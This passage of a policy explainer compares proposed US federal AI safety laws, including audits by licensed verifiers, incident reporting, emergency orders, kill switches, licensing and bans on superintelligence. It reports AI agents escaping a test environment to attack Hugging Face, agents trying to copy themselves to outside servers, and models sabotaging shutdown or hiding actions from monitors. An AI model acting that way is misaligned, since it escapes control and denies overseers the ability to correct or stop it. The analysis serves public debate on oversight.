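State laws already require this and cover much the same subjects, but the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for each subject and review them at least once a year. A rule could, for example, require a developer to name the tests it runs and the result that would stop a release. A developer could still weaken its framework if the framework met the minimum requirements and the developer published its reasons, as the state laws also require.

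Every year, the developer would also have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it was following its framework. GAAIA gave this job to the IVOs, but under the July bill the auditor wouldn't need a license. The rules closely resemble those in Illinois. Bullock's criticism of the Illinois audits applies to these too, because the Under Secretary would get detailed powers over IVOs but few over the annual auditors.

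Registration would resemble the filings that New York and Illinois will require. A privately held company would have to list everyone who owned 5% or more. A company could be penalized $10,000 a day for missing or false filings, ten times the penalty in those two states.

### Reports on models and incidents

As under the state laws, every frontier developer would have to publish a report by the time it released a new model. Major changes to an existing model, such as releasing its weights, would also require a report. A developer that released a model in confidence for security reasons could delay publication, but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview might qualify for this delay.

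The incident rules are much stricter than GAAIA's. A developer would have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, and the period would start at the same point as in New York and Illinois.

The bill also covers more incidents than the state laws do. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face might not qualify under the state laws but would almost certainly have qualified under the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the bill, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

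But the bill doesn't define loss of control. If the term covers every agent that briefly leaves a test environment, officials could receive a great many reports. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to California's lawsuit. A narrow reading would let companies decide which incidents mattered.

Members of the public could report incidents confidentially through the same channel. Employees could use it too, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill dropped GAAIA's whistleblower protection.

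### How the licensed verifiers would work

IVOs would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were good enough, including for models it used only internally. To be licensed as an IVO, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

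An IVO would report at least every six months and send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask it to soften them first. If the report arrived on March 1, the developer would have until March 15 to tell the IVO in writing what it had done, or meant to do, about each recommended correction. The IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether this was enough. By March 31, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

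The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check an IVO's findings. If an IVO decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could consider an emergency order against the model.

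Except in an emergency, the gap that Bullock found in GAAIA mostly remains. The July bill penalizes a developer that doesn't hire an IVO, withholds records, fails to respond to a report or misrepresents what it has done, but it doesn't penalize a developer for rejecting the IVO's advice. Replying that it intended to change nothing would apparently satisfy the law. The developer would then have to publish at least a summary of the criticism, which might embarrass it and help anyone who later sued.

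One clause does tell the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". An ambitious Under Secretary might use it to make developers accept corrections. But it appears in a list of rules about licensing IVOs, so a court might decide that it covers only failings by the IVOs.

The system would also start slowly. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have had until June 30, 2027 to write the licensing rules. Even if the first IVO got its license that day, the largest developers would have had until June 30, 2028 to hire one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, predicts in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the market for these services will take years to set up.

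### How much would violations cost?

The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If Alder, the largest invented company, broke one rule for 30 days, it could owe $30 million, or 0.15% of its annual revenue of about $20 billion. A year-long violation would cost it at most $365 million, or about 1.8%. Birch earns about $1 billion a year, so a 30-day violation could cost it up to 3% of its revenue. A flat fine is harder on Birch, although Alder probably has the more capable models.

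A court order may be a better deterrent than the fine. The U.S. attorney general could ask a judge to order a developer to comply, and a developer that defied the order would risk much larger penalties for contempt. State attorneys general could also sue if they opted in to receive the reports, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on the administration in power. But a state's case would pause if the federal government sued over the same violations.

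### Can auditors paid by developers be independent?

Under the July bill, a very large developer chooses its own IVO and would presumably pay it, since the bill provides no other funding. An IVO that wants to keep its customer has a reason to be lenient, which Bullock also worried about with the Illinois audits.

The small number of potential clients makes this worse. A big accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, but only a handful of developers are likely to be in the top tier. An IVO might have two clients, and offending one could cost it half its income. The bill doesn't stop a developer from changing IVOs after a critical report, though the Under Secretary could try to address this in the licensing rules.

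The licensing system is the main protection. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe. It would have a defense if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make, which gives it a good reason to document the problems it finds. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

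Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes, except where willful misconduct causes death or serious injury, and a victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might persuade more organizations to enter a risky business. But it would leave them accountable mainly to the Under Secretary, although Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, praised the bill in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, for creating verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". An Under Secretary who didn't care much about safety could license weak IVOs and leave them unsupervised.

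Fathom developed the IVO model and takes no money from AI developers, so their funding doesn't explain its support for the idea. But the industry would pay the IVOs' fees. The Under Secretary would have to decide how IVOs can still be independent of the industry, and whether former employees of the developers could work for them. A strict rule on staff would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

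### Can anyone measure whether benefits outweigh risks?

IVOs would have to judge developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The simplest way to apply this would be to require

B > p × D

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and D the damage it would do. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and the possible catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage. The model passes if the probability is below 5%. An IVO that put it at 2% would approve the developer's precautions, while one that put it at 10% would not. No record of past AI catastrophes exists from which to work out who was right.

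The formula also gives strange results even when the numbers are known. A model with $500 billion in benefits could have almost a 50% chance of causing the same trillion-dollar disaster and still pass. The people who benefit may also not be the ones in danger.

The standard also lets developers skip cheap precautions. If the $50 billion model had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected damage would be $40 billion, so it would pass. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the chance to 1% would prevent $30 billion in expected damage, but the standard wouldn't require it. A better test would be whether each further precaution was worth its cost.

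The bill doesn't prescribe this formula, and an IVO could give extra weight to very large disasters. The Under Secretary could also use the minimum rules for assessments to require a margin of safety. Without such rules, two licensed IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

Supporters reply that fixed technical standards would be worse. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it licenses organizations to judge each developer's framework instead of writing detailed standards into law. According to the June opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the country needs private verifiers because "the tests don't exist yet", and competition might produce them faster than a government office would.

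This is a fair argument for flexibility, but it also means the law would require assessments before anyone knew how to do them well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework because the framework's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that nobody has developed yet.

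Even without a reliable value for p, an IVO could check whether a safeguard stops the attacks it is supposed to stop, whether an intruder could reach the model weights, and whether anyone reads the alerts when an agent misbehaves. These checks would catch a careless developer, but they wouldn't settle a disagreement between a careful developer and a careful critic about how dangerous a model is.

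Developers would make that judgment first. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves AI companies to decide whether a risky model is worth releasing, although they have strong incentives to release it. An IVO would give a second opinion, but a developer wouldn't need its approval to release a model.

### Trahan's November revisions

Many safety groups had welcomed the July bill but asked for changes. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it had flaws. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, sought a September markup and new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

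Trahan's November 19 revisions deal with several of the weaknesses. Obernolte hasn't formally joined her, though she says they are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Corrective orders are the most important addition. They would legally require a developer to fix a failing. A developer could no longer decline an evaluator's advice and remain within the law, which would close the gap that Bullock identified in June.

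Developers would also be assigned evaluators instead of choosing their own. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this. Factories there used to choose and pay their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

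The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assignment alone would be enough. Pollution is also much easier to measure and recheck than catastrophic risk. But assignment would at least remove an evaluator's fear of losing a client and stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

The revisions also guarantee evaluators' access. The July bill already entitles an IVO to access staff, systems and unredacted records, but lets the developer impose "reasonable security protocols". If these restrict its review, the IVO describes the limitation in its report. A firmer guarantee would help an evaluator that needed to see something the developer considered too sensitive. It would also increase the number of outsiders who could leak a valuable secret.

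One change would require developers to report near misses, such as when a firewall stops an agent from copying itself to an outside server. Under the July text, a failed attempt like this might not count as an incident. American aviation authorities have collected confidential reports of close calls since the 1970s, because close calls are far more common than crashes and can expose the same faults.

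The reporting duty would also extend to incidents that a developer *should* have known about. In the July bill, the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer learns the relevant facts, so a company that monitors its agents badly may never have to report anything. If OpenAI missed early signs that its agents had escaped, as California alleges, it could have breached the revised rule well before Hugging Face told it about the attack. However, a developer could be judged unfairly in hindsight, because a warning that looks obvious after an attack may have been one of thousands of alerts at the time.

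Even with these changes, Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills under discussion, because it has no binding federal safety standards. An official who issued a corrective order would still rely largely on an evaluator's judgment of what was adequate.

### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, proposed by Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah), would have the government do more of the work. The three published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2.

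The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer proposal would require safety frameworks and incident reports, as the FRONTIER Act would, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said the proposal "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

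The main difference is that the SAFE AI Act would, according to Hashim and colleagues, place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, so a developer couldn't pass by following a weak framework of its own.

Government evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for contracts, but they would depend on Congress for their budget and the administration for their instructions. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, and an administration that opposed regulation could leave the evaluators' jobs unfilled. Much higher salaries at the companies they inspect might also tempt them. Private IVOs could pay more and try different methods, and the administration would have a harder time suppressing their published reports. Congress could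 use both, with IVOs doing the routine assessments and government staff repeating some of them.

If the government set the standards, CAISI or another office would still have to decide which tests to use and what results make a model safe enough, and update those decisions as models improved. The advantage is that every developer would face the same published standard, whereas two IVOs could apply different ones.

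Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect 18 months after passage. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is progressing so quickly. The July FRONTIER Act would require frameworks and compliance audits after a year, but its IVOs would probably take at least as long to become available as the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators.

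## What would let the government delay, stop or ban a model?

Under most of these audit rules, a developer could release a model even after an audit found it dangerous. Other proposals would let the federal government intervene. The mildest would only require developers to show officials a model before launch, and the strictest would ban companies from building some kinds of AI.

### Access before launch

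Senator Warner proposed compulsory access twice in 2026. His Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, from July, would make developers give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before launch. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that developers wouldn't need the government's approval or have to fix anything. The bill would give the NSA advance knowledge of the model, which is roughly what the administration's 30-day review provides when a developer volunteers.

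The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would go further. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

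The ordinary 30-day deadline is looser than those in the three state laws, which allow 15 days at most. The 45 days of access are stricter than anything now in force, and companies would object to the delay. But the added delay would often be shorter than 45 days, because a careful developer spends some weeks testing a finished model anyway. If it finished a model on March 1 and needed 30 days for its own tests, it could give the board access immediately and launch on April 15, 15 days later than it otherwise would have. If every significant fix restarted the 45 days, a developer that found a flaw in the last week would have a reason not to fix it, so the board would need an exception for safety fixes.

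The board would also need enough skilled testers, because the 45 days would run out whether or not anyone had examined the model properly. CAISI has only a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. Without more staff, the board would make developers wait six weeks but hardly review their models.

The workload would depend on which models the law covered. Another Warner draft from July (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have put a similar board inside NIST. It defined a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. Defining models by ability, as the June order also did, would avoid the main fault of a compute threshold. But people can modify almost any capable model to do something harmful, so the board might have had far more models to examine.

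Both of Warner's access periods count back from release, so a developer could use a finished model in its own research for months before officials saw it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about this. They wanted more examination of models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally", and binding government standards.

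### Compulsory federal tests

Access to a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will test it. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. That bill expired when that Congress ended. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a new one, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025.

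Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department is a plausible choice because its laboratories, which design American nuclear weapons, already have supercomputers and scientists who can work with classified material. The testers would have to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers and try jailbreaks at least as strong as those they expected in the real world. Where feasible, outside experts would also run blind evaluations.

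Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, give the department a model's code, training data, weights and other details. The duty would begin when a company took steps to start a training run, so the department could request information long before the model was finished.

A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be large enough to worry even the richest developers. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, caps the fine for an ordinary violation at $1 million a day.

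A developer whose model did badly in the tests would face much lighter consequences. The department would give it a formal report on the risks and develop recommendations for containing them. But the bill sets no passing score, and a developer that had cooperated could release the model anyway. The bill also doesn't specify how long before launch the tests must take place. The department might argue that taking part in the program includes waiting for the results, but a court could easily disagree.

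The sponsors seem to have intended the program as a first step. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including standards, certification and licensing requirements. It would also have to propose options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, called the program a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into an active one. Hawley described his aim more mildly in September 2026, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Two weeks later, he argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory tests before deployment.

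The blog post also noted that the bill provides no new money, so the department would have to take testers from other work. Collecting the weights of several leading models would give foreign spies another place to steal them from. The department could reduce that danger by testing a model on the developer's own computers, which the bill would allow.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the July bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike Warner's access rules, this power would cover training and internal use as well as release. It would also apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a licensed verifier. Senate negotiators have also drafted a power to block unsafe models as part of a wider bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate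 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Secretary wouldn't have to shut a model down completely. An order could block one group of users or one kind of use, or apply only until the developer added a particular safeguard. There would be two types:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding that gives the facts and reasons |
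| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days |
| Can the Secretary repeat it? | Only on materially different facts | Yes, with a new finding each time |
| Can a court review it? | Not until a final order follows, except on constitutional claims | Yes |
| Does the public see it? | Not necessarily | Yes, with redactions |

A provisional order would have to come first. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would have to describe what created the risk, what the developer had to stop doing, and what would end the restriction. Congress would get a copy within three days.

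The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill doesn't define that term, so it's unclear how strong the evidence must be. The Secretary could issue a final order only after the hearing, or after the 10 days had passed without a request.

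The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The court would decide whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, which is the usual test for a federal agency's decisions and gives officials some room for error. The developer could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary would answer within 14 days.

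Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Alder, the invented company with $20 billion in annual revenue, takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find a very profitable model worth the fine. But anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and executives are unlikely to risk that for a product launch.

The main legal uncertainty is what makes a risk imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. But a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material *chance* of a disaster, so a model could arguably present one now even if the disaster was years away. Under that reading, the Secretary could suspend many advanced models. A court might hold that an imminent risk must be more than a catastrophic risk that already exists, but the bill would be clearer if it said how soon the disaster must be likely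 to happen.

A power this broad would be open to political misuse. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but could overrule that official. The Secretary could also choose the officer who ran the hearing, whereas an airline grounded by the Federal Aviation Administration can appeal to a separate board. If the Secretary issued a provisional order and let it expire, a court could apparently review it only on a constitutional claim. A Secretary who disliked a company could therefore delay its launch for several weeks, though only once on the same facts.

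These worries are realistic. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators questioned the administration about its treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) called that treatment haphazard. Section 8 would still improve on the Fable 5 restriction, when Anthropic got no detailed reasons, no hearing and no end date. A Secretary could also misuse the power by ignoring a friendly company's dangerous model, and Section 8 would not require the Secretary to act on a verifier's warning.

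Emergency orders would work badly once a developer had released a model's weights. An order would cover modified versions and, unless it exempted them, later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, so the developer couldn't escape it by retraining the model under a new name. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them. It probably wouldn't apply to a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, and it couldn't delete copies abroad.

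### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also limit the government's other powers. Rep. Trahan's office describes it as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the clause expressly includes the president. Officials could not use export controls, the Defense Production Act or any other law for this purpose unless that law expressly referred to Section 8. If they tried, their action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

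Developers would benefit from knowing the procedure in advance. The clause would also stop an administration from choosing whichever older law offered the least protection.

Whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the restriction. In his letter about Fable 5, Lutnick cited foreign military-intelligence uses and national security, not a catastrophe as the bill defines it. Another Secretary could write a similar letter and argue that the clause didn't apply. Anthropic could reply that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. That would be enough under the bill, but Anthropic would have to prove it.

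Oddly, officials would have to follow a careful procedure when they feared a catastrophe but might avoid it when they feared a smaller harm. Congress could fix this by extending the clause to any restriction based on what a model can do.

### A dangerous model three weeks before launch

Suppose all of these bills were law, and one of the largest developers planned to launch a model on June 22. On June 1, the developer's own tests show that the finished model can break into well-defended computer networks.

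Under Warner's September bill, the AI Safety Board would have had access since May 8, so it might have found the problem first. Otherwise, the developer would have to report a newly discovered ability only if it counted as a safety or security incident. The deadline would be June 4 if the ability posed an imminent threat to national security, and July 1, nine days after the launch, if it didn't. The board could enforce its standards, so its ability to act would depend largely on whether it had already written one on hacking ability.

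Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department might know of the danger from its own tests or from results it had requested from the developer. The developer wouldn't have to volunteer them. The department could describe the danger and recommend precautions, but a developer that had cooperated could still launch the model on June 22.

The FRONTIER Act would give the developer's verifier, its IVO, the right to see the test results. If the IVO decided on June 4 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary by June 7. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on June 8, two weeks before the launch. That order would expire by July 23. If the developer waited until June 18 to ask for a hearing, the decision would be due by July 18, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order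 issued on July 20 would last until October 18, delaying the launch by almost 17 weeks, or longer if the Secretary renewed the order.

A small frontier developer would be a harder case because it would have no IVO, and a newly discovered ability isn't one of the four kinds of incident it would have to report. It would have to publish a report on the model by June 22, but the Secretary might not hear about the danger before then. Early access of the kind Warner proposes would help most here, because it would give the Secretary a reason to use the emergency power in time.

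### The kill switch bill

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require developers to be able to turn off their models and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so.

The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, if the company offers the technology to others and receives at least $500 million a year in revenue from it. Because the computing threshold is in dollars rather than operations, a developer could use twice as much computing before the law applied if the price halved. Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, which could correct for this.

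A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. The department could also require less drastic options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or going back to an earlier version. These would matter if hospitals or power companies depended on the model, because a sudden shutdown could itself do harm.

Companies can already do much of this. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 for everyone on the evening it received Lutnick's letter. But it would be useful to confirm that a shutdown works when a model resists it, and the legal power to order a shutdown would be new.

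The Secretary could use that power only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The others don't require any harm. They include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator didn't intend.

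The bill is narrower than Lieu suggested in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), where he said that the company or the government must be able to shut down a model if it turned out that it "might have" a catastrophic risk. The bill wouldn't let the government act on a test result alone, so it wouldn't stop the June 22 launch.

It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran promoted the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered it. The government's best reply would be that the agents were no longer in a test once they attacked another company's computers. Congress could settle the point by adding a few words.

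Developers would have less protection than under Section 8. They would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as denied if they heard nothing for five days. But they could go directly to a federal appeals court, without waiting for a second order. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

A kill switch doesn't work on a model that anyone can download. Lieu acknowledged that the bill doesn't cover open-weight models, because "people just take them and they can change whatever it is they want". A developer also couldn't turn off a copy that had escaped to someone else's computers.

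### Licensing, on the model of drug approval

All of these bills let a developer launch a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. A licensing requirement would instead make the developer get government approval before launching. In 2026, administration officials discussed a system modeled on drug approval, but the June executive order did not create one.

A drug company first tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the medicine on people, usually in several stages. The company gives the results to the FDA, which decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. This final review alone commonly takes about ten months.

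The biggest change for AI under a licensing law would be that the developer had to show a model was safe, instead of the Secretary having to justify stopping it. If competent evaluators disagreed about how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe, the Secretary might lack the evidence to stop it under Section 8, and the developer would launch it. Under a licensing law, the same disagreement might leave the developer unable to show that the model was safe, so it would stay off the market. Testing for catastrophic risk is still unreliable, so the burden of proof could decide many cases.

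Licensing is also the only one of these approaches that deals well with open-weight models, since the government would decide before anyone could copy them. Drug law is a precedent for regulating internal use, because a company needs clearance before the first human trial as well as before the first sale. The SAFE AI Act comes close to licensing in this respect, since its government standards would apply before both internal use and release.

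But approving AI models would be harder than approving drugs. A pill stays the same after approval, and it mostly harms patients, whom doctors can count and compare with others. Developers change their models constantly, users find new things to do with them, and the worst harm might come from one user in a hundred million. An approval could be out of date as soon as someone discovered a new jailbreak.

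A ten-month review would also be very long for AI. At the pace that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, AI's cyber abilities would double about twice during such a review, and a foreign competitor might have a much better model by the end. A shortage of testers would be more serious than under Warner's bill, because an unexamined model would stay off the market instead of launching on day 45. An official who wanted to hurt a company could also do it by reading its application slowly, without having to invent an emergency.

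A narrower licensing system might avoid the worst of these problems. Congress could require licenses only for models whose measured danger reached a set level, and give officials 60 days to approve each one or explain in writing why not. It would still have to decide what happened when officials missed the deadline. If the agency was understaffed, automatic approval would let dangerous models through, while automatic rejection would keep safe ones out.

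### Bans and pauses

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to go much further. His draft Senate bill from March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. On September 3 he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development. He was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

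On September 23, Sen. Sanders unveiled a bill to ban AI "superintelligence" and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the legislation (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). His office says the ban would cover systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. Advanced AI development would stop until the department was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

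The regulator would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law would face what the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company. A person could get up to 20 years in prison, which the summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

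If superintelligence would escape human control and researchers don't know how to prevent that, a ban is a more logical response than an annual audit. But deciding what to ban is hard. Current models already beat most people at some tasks and fail at others, so a ban would need a test for when models "surpass human intelligence". The ban on dangerous abilities could apply to models people use today, and removing those abilities might also remove ones that defenders need.

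Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill defines artificial superintelligence more carefully, as AI that can work independently for long periods toward broad goals, can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and could "potentially" change itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. Even under this definition, one expert might say that a current model already qualifies, while another might say that none will for ten years. That ambiguity does little harm in this bill, which uses the definition only to tell officials what to study, but a law that sends people to prison needs a clearer one.

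A pause has a similar problem. The simplest version would forbid any training run above a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations. But if better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could stay just under the limit and still get results that would have taken about 8 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. The developer could also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. A pause that covered research into better methods would close these gaps, but inspectors would then have to decide which experiments at universities and software companies were legal.

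The moratorium on new data centers would be much easier to enforce, because officials can see whether someone is building one. But it would slow AI gradually, by limiting the computing power available in later years. Developers could keep training models in the data centers they already had.

Opponents of regulation often try to delay a new agency or keep it short of money, but doing that here would prolong Sanders's pause. An administration that wanted to end the pause quickly could set up the department, approve weak rules and declare the process ready. China could continue developing AI in the meantime. Sanders's bill calls for work toward a worldwide ban, but the American pause would take effect without one.

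Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has suggested a narrower target: recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a still better one, possibly faster than people can check the results. In a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for Senate majority leader, he urged the next leader to "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement" (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). Amodei, by comparison, has called for speed limits on it.

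A ban on recursive self-improvement would target the process that worries many researchers most and leave most uses of AI alone. But developers already use AI to help build their next models, so lawmakers would have to decide how much help to allow. Requiring a person to approve each change might achieve little if that person approved a thousand a day without understanding them. A stricter rule could limit the computing power AI systems may use for experiments they run themselves, or require a person to approve each large training run before it starts. This work happens inside the companies, long before any launch, so the government would need inspectors there to enforce any of these rules.

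## Could a duty of care, liability or whistleblower protection do the work?

Most of these proposals would tell developers which steps to take or let officials overrule them. Congress could instead let each developer choose its own steps and make carelessness expensive. Senators discussed a general duty of care in September 2026, and other members want to make it easier to sue AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wants to protect employees who report dangers. These ideas would work well alongside audits and testing, but none would reliably prevent the largest disasters.

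### The Senate's duty of care

Three senators led the September talks: Republican majority leader John Thune of South Dakota, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Almost everything the public knows about their draft comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. Stan noted on September 14 that no text was public. The senators do not appear to have released any since, and the talks later collapsed.

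US Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would require companies with the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (September 11, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (September 14, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its models. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws on these risks.

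The negotiators were still discussing the courts' role. If the government had to persuade a judge before blocking a model, the developer could launch it unless the judge acted in time. If the government could block the model first, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the model would stay off the market while the developer sued.

They also hadn't agreed in public on which risks mattered. Cruz wrote that he wanted to address biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, also wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could help with sophisticated cyberattacks. A law that covered only Cruz's list would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

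Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Courts have long experience with this word from negligence cases. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbor, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the loss. If a precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability. Under this test, a developer that skipped a $1 billion safeguard against $30 billion in expected damage would be negligent, although the FRONTIER Act's standard might allow it.

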